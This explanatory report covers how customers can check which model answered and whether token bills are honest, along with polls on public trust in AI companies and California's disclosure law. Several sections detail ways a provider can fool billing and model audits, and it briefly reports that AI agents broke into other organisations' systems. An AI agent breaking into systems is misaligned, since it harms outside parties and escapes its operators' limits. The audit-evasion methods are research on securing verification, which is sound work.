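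An older test, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares answers character by character. It falsely flagged a Mistral service run by Hugging Face in every trial, because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test had flagged the service only 19% of the time.

A provider can also hide a substitute by serving the real model most of the time. Cai and colleagues found that when an 8-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, the character-by-character test flagged the mix about as often as it wrongly flagged the real model alone. If the substitute costs half as much to run, this mix cuts the provider's computing costs by 10%.

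An auditor could do better by asking more questions. Replacing only a fifth of the answers makes the overall difference about a fifth as large, and statistical tests generally need about 25 times as many samples to detect it. The rank-based test would need 2,500 questions, and the output would cost less than $2. But a test that sensitive may also flag harmless differences, such as those between two kinds of chip.

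#### Closed models

All these tests need a trusted copy of the model being checked. Anyone can download Llama, but outsiders have no copy of Claude, ChatGPT's models or Gemini. Zhu and colleagues therefore limit their method to open-weight models, and they have not tested it against a provider that knows how the method works.

Customers of a closed model can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. A toxicology laboratory could save several hundred answers to a fixed set of questions in January, collect new answers to the same questions in March, and test whether the two sets differ. It would have to pay for both sets, and it could not use the rank-based score, which requires the model's own probabilities. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which allows a much stronger test, but providers can withhold them. In March 2025, OpenAI reported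 probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, and Anthropic reported none.

This kind of comparison can detect a change but not its cause. New weights, compression, a different system prompt or a faulty server could all produce the same result, and the Claude Code faults made answers worse without any change to the weights. The comparison also can't detect a cheaper model if the provider has served it since the first day.

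### Is the bill right?

Most of the tokens on a bill may be hidden reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a usage record from OpenAI's o4-mini. It lists 130 input tokens and 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning, so the customer could read only 11% of the output. OpenAI and Google both bill hidden reasoning as output.

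Researchers have proposed several ways to check the provider's count. Two of them work even if the provider keeps the reasoning secret from customers.

#### CoIn: scoring samples of the reasoning

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider commit to its hidden reasoning before anyone inspects it. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and uses software chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each token, it then computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if anything in the input changes. It repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and sends that one to the auditor. After that, the provider can't alter any token without changing the final hash.

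The customer then picks a random share of the blocks, 30% by default, and asks to check about a tenth of the tokens in each. The hashes show whether these tokens belong to the original set. Two small neural networks score how well the tokens fit their block and how well the block fits the answer, which should expose random filler. In the team's own experiments, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of padded records, but only 40.1% when forged tokens made up a tenth of the total.

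In *Token Inflation* (May 2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues beat CoIn by copying genuine blocks. A copy of a relevant block is as relevant as the original, so it gets the same score. By repeating the whole reasoning record, they inflated the token count by an average of 1,469% without detection. At that rate, an honest charge of $100 would rise to $1,569 if it were all for hidden reasoning, or to about $1,422 if reasoning made up $90 of it.

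The 1,469% figure applies to an audit that does not check for duplicates, though such a check would be easy to add. The researchers evaded one by adding a few tokens to each copy, but this reduced the inflation from repeating the whole record to 687%. Copying only the block that CoIn rated most relevant, with similar small changes, still produced inflation of 985%.

Customers would probably notice if a $100 job started to cost $1,569, and the provider would look far more expensive than its rivals to anyone comparing effective prices. A dishonest provider would be safer adding 10% or 20%. CoIn's own results show that it is also weak at detecting small additions.

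#### PALACE: predicting the length

Wang and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, designed PALACE, which estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. The provider supplies examples that include the full reasoning, and a small language model learns from them to predict the number of tokens. The auditor flags a bill that is too far from the prediction.

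The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true number, and 64% of the predictions in one test met that standard. A check using that margin would therefore flag many honest bills and miss many padded by 20%. Totals over thousands of requests are better evidence than any single bill, because random errors tend to cancel out.

Hoque and colleagues tampered with the auditor's training examples by putting the phrase "Think harder" at the start of the answers in about 5% of them and overstating the token counts for those answers. The trained auditor's estimates then rose by an average of 247% when the phrase appeared, so a provider could have charged about $347 for $100 of reasoning.

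An auditor could prevent this by getting its training examples from another source, but the provider would still write the answers. When the researchers had another model rewrite answers at greater length, PALACE's estimates rose by 30%, although the amount of reasoning had not changed.

#### A martingale test of reported counts

Velasco and colleagues proposed the third audit in 2025 for services that show customers the reasoning. Even when the text is visible, the number of tokens is uncertain, because the same text can be divided in several ways. For example, "unhelpful" could be one token or two ("un" and "helpful"). The auditor samples possible divisions of the text to estimate how many tokens to expect, then subtracts that estimate from the reported count.

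The auditor then combines the differences from many requests into a running score, which works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the provider overcharges. The money grows when a count is too high and shrinks when it is too low. If the provider is honest, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the auditor raises the alarm if it does. The method takes its name from the martingale, which in probability theory is a running total in a fair game.

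The weakness is that gains and losses multiply. If each small undercharge reduces the gambler's money by 40%, nine of them leave about 1 cent of the dollar, and a huge overcharge that multiplies the money by 100 only brings it back to about $1. Hoque and colleagues used a similar pattern, reporting 41 tokens too few for nine requests out of ten and 10,000 too many for the tenth. Over 1,000 requests the total was 50.85% too high, so a $100 bill became about $151, and the audit never raised an alarm.

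A much simpler check, comparing the number of tokens claimed with the number of characters in the text, would probably have caught this pattern. The figures imply that an honest request averaged about 1,900 tokens, or about 7,600 characters at roughly four characters per token of English. The provider was therefore claiming about 11,900 tokens for a typical text of 7,600 characters, although a token of English normally covers at least one character. The researchers also escaped detection by adding 2,000 tokens to every other request, which would pass this check. They could do so because the auditor's estimates for honest requests were too high, and auditors can only partly correct that bias. When customers can see all the text, charging by the character would avoid the problem, since both sides can count characters.

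#### Why the provider's own evidence cannot settle the matter

Hoque and colleagues trace the three failures to the same two weaknesses. First, the audits all measure things that usually correlate with the number of tokens the model generated, such as the relevance of a block, rather than the number itself. A provider can change those things without doing more work. Second, the provider supplies the evidence, so it can often run the audit privately, discard records that fail, and submit one that passes.

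In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's example, a car owner asks the garage for the old parts, which are useful evidence because they came out of the car. CoIn's commitment is more like a box of parts that the garage packed and sealed itself. The seal shows that nobody has changed the contents since, but it doesn't show where the parts came from.

Auditors can still make cheating riskier. If they choose CoIn's scoring network only after the provider has committed to its record, at most 28% of forged blocks pass, down from 73%. At that rate, a cheating provider would pass five independent checks less than 0.2% of the time. However, a stricter check that caught 95% of copied blocks with one altered token had a false alarm rate of 7.4%, and it caught only 56% of those with ten.

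In these experiments, the researchers inflated the counts themselves, using public collections of reasoning, and did not examine any commercial provider's bills. Their results show how much overcharging could go undetected, not whether any provider overcharges. The study also does not cover unnecessary reasoning that a model actually does, which even an accurate count would not reveal.

### Evidence that does not rest on the provider's word

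#### Trusted hardware

Some chips can run software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the software and weights inside and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls. A customer can check whether the hash in this signed statement, called an attestation, matches the published hash of the advertised model.

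Cai and colleagues measured how much the sealed system slowed a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. The model produced 15.4% fewer tokens per second when handling one request at a time, but only 2.9% fewer with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy service operates. That slowdown is small enough that a company could use the system for every request, though a frontier model spread over many chips might slow down more.

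Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company, so a stolen signing key or a flaw in the chip could make attestations worthless. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that this protection does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic serves some requests on Google's chips, so it could not currently cover all its traffic this way.

Customers can use the hash of a closed model's weights to confirm that the same weights ran in January and March, but they need a trustworthy auditor to examine the weights and confirm that they are the ones the company advertised.

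The sealed area could also count tokens and sign a receipt, which would settle disputes over visible text. Hidden reasoning is harder to verify, because a provider could pad the text before the sealed area counts it. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the receipt has to be tied to the model's computation, for example by running the model itself in the sealed area.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* introduces a report, written with Pattern Labs, on using verifiably trustworthy servers to protect model weights and users' data. This kind of verification could also show customers which model had answered, but only if it covered the model's weights as well as the server's software.

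#### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can also prove mathematically, without special chips, that a particular model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, a system the company developed with academic cryptographers. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to each answer it chooses, showing that those weights produced it. Anthropic says this could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, or an attacker who tampers with the output.

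Checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. A model's work is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. To check the result, somebody can pick 1,000 random numbers, multiply them by the second grid and then the first, and compare the outcome with the same numbers multiplied by the claimed result. This takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong result is very unlikely to pass. Proofs for whole models are far more elaborate, but they also rely on random checks that a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

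Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Song explains that a similar figure, 71 to 93 times, compares the time needed to produce the proof with the time a fast commercial-style system takes to read the same text. Models write more slowly than they read, so the multiple for a whole answer should be lower.

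*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival to FlashProve and compares the two. Solberg has a reason to stress FlashProve's gaps, but the paper also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs, hidden weights and a much larger model.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | Qwen models with about 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
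| What a standard proof covers | One token, the model's first choice after the text | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stopped |
| Size of proof | About 19 MB | About 110 to 500 MB |
| Keeps weights secret | Yes | No |

FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. It does not check the random sampling of tokens, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. Sable covers these points, but each of its proofs reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits only open-weight models for now.

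A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as much computing time as the answer and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Proofs could be prohibitively expensive for a frontier model. Anthropic spent about 15 cents to deliver each dollar of sales in early 2026, so if proofs multiplied that cost by 70, proving a dollar's worth of answers would cost more than $10. This estimate is rough because the 15 cents covers more than computing and the multiple is for reading text.

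Proving one answer in 1,000 would cost only about a cent per dollar of sales, and random checks could still be effective at catching substitutions. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for 20% of its answers, the share that went unnoticed in the character-by-character test. If a customer demands complete proofs for 30 answers chosen at random, the chance that all 30 came from the advertised model is about 0.1%. The provider would have to commit to any hidden prompt and reasoning before learning which answers the customer had picked.

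A more basic difficulty is that both systems prove answers from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whereas commercial services use faster arithmetic with rounding. For one Qwen model, Solberg found that the two versions had the same first choice for only 86.3% of tokens. Using whole numbers may reduce quality only slightly, since the whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. But a provider that honestly runs the usual version would often be unable to prove its answers.

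Song's system, FlashProve-Next, accepts rounding errors and checks a random sample of the steps the service ran. At the default setting, a provider could cheat by skipping just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation requires about 6.6 times as many samples. The prototype took 450 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so it is far from ready for a frontier service.

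#### Running the request again

If an outsider has the model's weights, the simplest check is to run the request again. The outsider already has the answer, so the model can process all the tokens together instead of generating them one at a time, which is much faster.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison more precise by using the model's internal numbers instead of its text. Text-based tests often miss compression because slightly different internal numbers can still produce the same words. The provider attaches a compact record of the internal numbers, and the checker compares it with those from the second run, allowing for small differences between chips. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 33 kilobytes for a 4,096-token answer. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or arithmetic precision,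 with no false alarms.

Rerunning requests could also settle many billing disputes. Given the hidden reasoning and the random numbers the service used to choose each token, the checker could test whether the model would have written that text. Copied blocks that fooled CoIn should stand out, because the model would have been unlikely to repeat itself that way.

The auditor needs the weights, the customer's request and any hidden system prompt. Frontier developers are unlikely to send their weights to an outside organisation, so the auditor would probably have to work on the company's premises or in sealed hardware. The customer also has to trust the auditor. Song describes a system called Verde that reduces the need for trust by having several operators run the same request and resolving any disagreement, so only one of them has to be honest. Verde requires special software to make the operators'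 results match exactly, which slows a model on a single chip by 58% to 98%.

#### A genuine model can still be unsafe

Attestations, proofs and repeat runs can show which computation produced an answer, but not whether the model is safe. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon would pass these checks as easily as one that refuses.

They could make safety tests more useful, though. If outside testers recorded the commitment for the version they examined, customers could check that they were using that version and not a later one. The benefit would still depend on how good the tests were.

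A commitment to hidden weights does not show that the model is as large as the company claims. Song cites a 2026 attack called Hollow-LLM, in which weights full of zeros or simple patterns make a supposedly large model trivial to run. To rule this out, somebody has to inspect the weights or test the model's abilities.

Commercial services also include more than one model. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover a single computation by the model, not the rest of the process, such as tools the provider runs. A dishonest provider could run the right model but give it made-up search results. Safety classifiers need separate proofs. The toxicology laboratory could learn that Claude Fable 5.2 had answered its question, but not whether a filter had been right to block the previous one.

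Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to check, because no customer receives an answer to verify. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast companies develop AI. Inspectors would also need a reliable list of the company's computers, since a proof about one computation does not show what the other machines were doing.

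## Surveys and experiments on public trust

Few people who use an AI model will ever read a system card or check a proof of which model answered them. Most decide how much to trust the company, and pollsters have repeatedly asked about this. The results depend heavily on what the question covers. Someone might trust ChatGPT to convert a recipe but not trust OpenAI with their medical records or the government to supervise either.

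Results also depend on who answers. Some pollsters choose people at random from the whole population, while others survey volunteers who sign up online. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when another pollster asked a random sample the same question.

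### Trust in companies, answers and governments

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of a random sample of 5,119 US adults. Respondents said how confident they were in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the government to regulate it effectively. The table shows the percentage with little or no confidence. Each party's figure includes people who lean towards it.

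| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| US government | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |

Overall distrust of companies seems not to have changed, but Republicans became more confident in them and Democrats less confident. Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Supporters of both parties were judging the same companies, so the opposite shifts probably have more to do with politics than with anything the companies did or disclosed.

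Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly in May 2026, down from 31% a year earlier. Among people aged 18 to 29, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. The overall figure was still higher than the 21% recorded in 2023, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). The question covers all businesses, so a respondent may have been thinking of a bank's chatbot rather than the company that trained the model.

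*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a Morning Consult poll of 1,048 US adults on 6 May that asked specifically about AI companies. The share who said AI companies could be trusted to use AI responsibly was 14 percentage points smaller than the share who said they could not. The gap was 18 points for large technology companies and 28 for the federal government. When asked about themselves, more respondents expressed trust than distrust, by 16 points. Morning Consult surveys online volunteers, so its comparisons between institutions are probably more reliable than the exact figures.

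Trust in a model's answers is a separate matter. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in March. When asked how often they could trust information generated by AI, 21% said "most" or "almost all" of the time, 49% said "only some of the time" and 27% said "hardly ever". "Only some of the time" may be the most accurate answer, since models are good at some tasks and bad at others. In a YouGov survey (2026), 32% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23% trusted it to make ethical ones.

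Many Americans want the government to regulate AI more but doubt that it can do so effectively. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. In Pew's survey from the same period, 67% doubted that the government could regulate it effectively. Together, these results imply that at least about a third of Americans hold both views. In September, 39% of adults said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

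#### Differences between countries

Morning Consult also asks people in 28 countries whether they trust ChatGPT to do the right thing. Laughlin reports net trust (the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it) of 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 21 in Japan, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust rose in most of the countries with published changes but fell in the United States, Canada and Australia.

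OpenAI's finances and published documents are the same in every country, so they cannot by themselves explain the 77-point gap between Nigeria and Canada. People in the two countries may expect different things from AI or hear different news about it. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to miss rural or less educated people, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

British distrust extends to the companies themselves. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. But tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

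### Profit, power and candour

Morning Consult showed Americans a list of criticisms of AI companies and asked which they agreed with. Thirty-one percent agreed that the companies put profit over the public good, 30% that they have too much influence, and 33% that they dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about risk. On a similar list of favourable statements, only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about the limits and risks of their products, and 12% that their leaders are generally credible.

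These shares are probably low because people were choosing from a long list. Only 31% agreed that AI companies were moving too fast, but when Pew asked only about the pace of AI, 63% said it was advancing too quickly. The gap is even larger for extinction. In May, 20% agreed that there was a real risk of AI products ending human civilisation. Roser notes that in September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. He takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely. The 31% who objected to companies' pursuit of profit is therefore most useful in comparison with other items on the list, such as the misuse of personal data, which was about as common a complaint.

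Survey questions about wealth are rarer and less direct. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans think businesses have raised prices more than necessary to increase their profits. The finding is about businesses in general, so it isn't evidence about AI prices, but a company that raises its prices for good reasons will still face that suspicion. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people thought AI companies had too much influence on lawmakers.

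Richer people trusted AI companies more. Among Americans earning at least $100,000, the share who trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly was 11 percentage points larger than the share who did not. Among those earning under $50,000, it was 22 points smaller. Resentment of concentrated wealth could explain this difference, but so could better-paid people being more likely to own shares or have jobs in which AI is useful.

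Some striking survey results are weak evidence of how people view a particular company. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reported that more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI. In October, however, 83% of all adults told Navigator Research that they were unfamiliar with Amodei. Younger people may follow AI more closely, but many respondents were probably expressing distrust of anyone who runs an AI company. Morning Consult found that 73% of Americans had no opinion about whether to trust Anthropic.

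Quinnipiac found that 76% of respondents thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, while 12% thought they were. The result had barely changed since April 2025, even though developers had published many more documents. Most people have probably not read those documents, and the question also covers employers and shops that use AI without telling anyone.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

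Pew and Gallup asked about trust in companies before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so the surveys cannot measure how those incidents affected trust.

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) asked the same question in September and at the start of October, and found that opinion of AI had improved. The share with a favourable view rose from 42% to 46%, and the share with an unfavourable view fell from 51% to 45%. This happened even though, by the October survey, the incidents were well known, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and the heads of the leading companies had called for slower development.

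Part of that could be chance. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, a share could move by four points without any real change in opinion. But some groups moved much further. Net favourability, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, rose from −10 to +12 points among men aged 55 and over and from −1 to +15 among Republicans. Between the two surveys, President Trump held a summit with technology leaders and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, which may have reassured some Republicans. But both groups had been about as favourable in December 2025 as they were in October, so people may simply have been unusually anxious in September.

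Labow reported that in late September, 64% of a random sample of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly, almost the same as the 63% in Pew's February survey. The two surveys offered slightly different answer choices, so this comparison could miss a small change in opinion, but a large change is unlikely.

People who already thought AI was moving too fast may have become more worried without changing their answer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in mid-September that 53% of Democrats considered the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry in Britain after the same warnings. The rise in worry seems to have been real but uneven, and in the United States at least some of it faded within weeks.

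The rise in concern about AI is much clearer over the longer term. Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Roser points out that only 9% were more excited than concerned.

### When disclosure lowers trust

Polls record what people think after years of news, advertising and personal experience. An experiment can isolate the effect of one piece of information by giving it to a random half of the participants.

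*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people and organisations that used AI in their work, including professors, managers and investment funds. Participants trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not mention it. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

These experiments were about users of AI, not the companies that develop it, but a developer deciding whether to report an accident faces a similar choice. Suppose disclosing the accident would lower public trust by 10 points and being exposed would lower it by 25. The developer then loses less trust on average by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below 40%. OpenAI's agents left thousands of edits on a public website, so that incident was fairly likely to come out, but a failure inside a company's own systems is much easier to hide.

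People can be right to lose trust after a company discloses a problem. Customers who learned from the system card about the hidden limit on Fable 5 had good reason to trust the product less. But people make a mistake when they punish the company that reports a problem and assume that competitors who report nothing have none.

Average trust is a poor measure of whether disclosure works. Suppose half the companies in an industry are careful, and 50% of the public trusts each company because nobody can tell which ones are careful. An accurate audit then raises trust in the careful companies to 80% and lowers trust in the others to 20%. The public is much better informed, but a poll about "AI companies" would still find average trust of 50%.

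Evidence that a product works may also persuade people less than its maker hopes. Quinnipiac University asked people to imagine an AI tool that had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on the human alone, and 81% wanted both. A computer scientist at the university took this as a sign of distrust, but wanting both can be sensible. If the AI misses 5% of tumours and the doctor misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss only 0.5%. In practice, both may miss tumours on the same difficult scans, so the benefit would be smaller.

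All respondents were asked this hypothetical question, so their answers cannot show how much the proof changed anyone's mind. To measure the value of an audit label, researchers would have to show it to some customers and not others, then compare what each group would pay. eBay's "top rated" badges had the largest effect for sellers with short track records, so a label might have less effect for ChatGPT than for an unknown competitor.

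### Why people use models they distrust

Americans have been using AI more but remain suspicious of it. In Pew's surveys, the share who used chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the question's wording changed. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily personal use rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025.

Laughlin reports that average net trust in ten leading AI brands rose from about 6 points in January 2025 to 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026, while use grew throughout. Laughlin notes that the drop coincided with news of layoffs, deepfakes and harm to chatbot users' mental health, but many other things also changed during those months, so the news may not have caused it.

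Individual surveys show the same mixture of use and distrust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% trusted its information most of the time. Another 4% gave no opinion on trust, so at least 26% had used AI for research but thought they could trust it only some of the time or hardly ever. That is about half of those who had used it for research.

Even frequent users are often pessimistic about AI. Among the heaviest users in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 34% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 23% expected a positive one. Navigator Research found that 35% of people with an unfavourable view of AI still used it every week.

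An unreliable tool can be worth using if its answers are quick to check. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to find a fact by hand, and five minutes to ask a chatbot and check the reply. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time, trying it first takes 13 minutes on average, including the manual searches after wrong answers. Trying it first would save time even if it were right only 30% of the time.

Other people have little choice about using AI. An employer may require it, and search engines put AI summaries above their results, which 60% of adults told Pew they read. More worryingly, people also use AI where mistakes are hard to spot. One in five told Pew that they used chatbots for medical advice, and ABC News' *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (2026) reported that few trusted it for financial guidance.

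Cancellations are better evidence of lost trust than survey answers, because customers give something up when they cancel. Some programmers cancelled their subscriptions when Claude Code got worse. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, a period in which the company began disclosing its models' break-ins (in July). Customers may have kept paying without approving, since the break-ins harmed other organisations and switching can be difficult.

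### Distrust among experts

Many experts, who can read the documents that most people ignore, are suspicious too. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) gave several reasons for the hostile reaction in September when leading companies endorsed a possible pause. Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while preparing to sell shares. Some critics thought a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage over smaller rivals, and others doubted the independence of safety organisations that employ former staff of the companies or accept free tokens from them. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei's proposals for regulation were sincere but would also be good for Anthropic's business. A financial motive is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not show that a warning is false.

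ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, included another objection, from Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. She said that talk of extinction drew attention away from present dangers such as military use. Asked about its motives, Anthropic said it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is stronger evidence of a company's motives because it costs money, but outsiders would need to know how long it lasted and what it covered.

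A former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that the public will not regard outside reviews of AI companies as independent, however well-intentioned, unless the reviewers have independent funding and guaranteed access. The article says companies should disclose how they fund reviewers and on what terms, and proposes that they pay into a separate non-profit that would fund reviewers.

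#### The November statement about Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who campaigns against AI risks. Both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, signed it. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to their newsletter *AISN #86*.

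The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Its organisers also point out that the company dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally in February. Anthropic has generally responded to criticism by saying that it takes safety seriously and wants regulation that would bind its competitors too. Although this answers the charge that the company ignores the danger, it does not address the charge that the company is adding to it.

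The number of signatures is weak evidence, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign and the organisers did not draw a random sample of experts. The signatories' specific grounds are more persuasive. Anyone can compare Anthropic's old and new policies, and the company had told investors eight days earlier that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. In July, the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic only a C+, the best grade of any company, so Anthropic could be the most careful frontier developer and still not be safe.

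The signers' main complaints are about things Anthropic had disclosed. Publishing more might help outsiders judge how dangerous its research is, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to the research itself.

### Separating wealth from secrecy

The polls cannot show whether people distrust AI companies because they are rich or because they are secretive. Both could contribute, along with fear of losing jobs, dislike of particular executives and stories about rogue agents. The largest companies have become richer while several of them have become less open, so a fall in trust over those years would fit either explanation.

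Comparing companies does not isolate the effect of wealth or secrecy on trust. Laughlin found that net trust in Google's Gemini rose by six points in the year to April 2026, while trust in OpenAI fell by about two and in xAI by more than five. Google's parent company is far richer than OpenAI, so wealth does not necessarily reduce trust. But people have used Google's search engine for decades, and their opinion of Gemini may reflect that experience more than anything Google has published about its models.

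An experiment could separate the effects of wealth and secrecy on trust by showing each participant one of four descriptions of a fictional company. The company would be worth either $2 trillion or $20 million, and it would either let an outside auditor publish its findings or refuse. Suppose 50% of participants trusted the small, open company, 40% the rich, open one, 35% the small, secretive one, and 15% the rich, secretive one. Wealth would then have reduced trust by 10 percentage points in an open company and by 20 in a secretive one. Researchers would need roughly 1,000 people per description to measure the difference between these two effects reliably.

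None of the polls varied wealth or secrecy in this way, and Schilke and Reimann varied disclosure but not wealth. Even the four-way experiment would measure only first reactions to an unfamiliar company. A real developer could test whether openness changes behaviour by giving a random group of customers access to an auditor's full findings and recording whether they renewed their subscriptions.

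## Laws and proposals for disclosure and independent audit

Frontier developers used to decide for themselves what to tell the public about safety. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that require some disclosure, and members of Congress have proposed adding compulsory outside checks. These rules deal mainly with catastrophes and contain almost nothing about whether customers get the model they paid for or an accurate bill.

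### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a summary by BillTrack50.

These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report must include the model's intended uses, the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and any role outsiders played. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies may redact trade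 secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions.

A company can put the whole report in its system card, so the act mostly requires companies to do by a deadline what they already usually do. A company that released a model weeks before publishing its safety results, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now probably be breaking the law.

Developers give other information only to officials. Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models every three months, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes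 that the office must begin annual, anonymized reports on these incidents by January 2027. A customer might learn that three serious incidents happened, but not which companies were responsible.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to manage these risks. A company may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. This protection does not cover reports to newspapers, so the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the German wiki would have needed some other protection.

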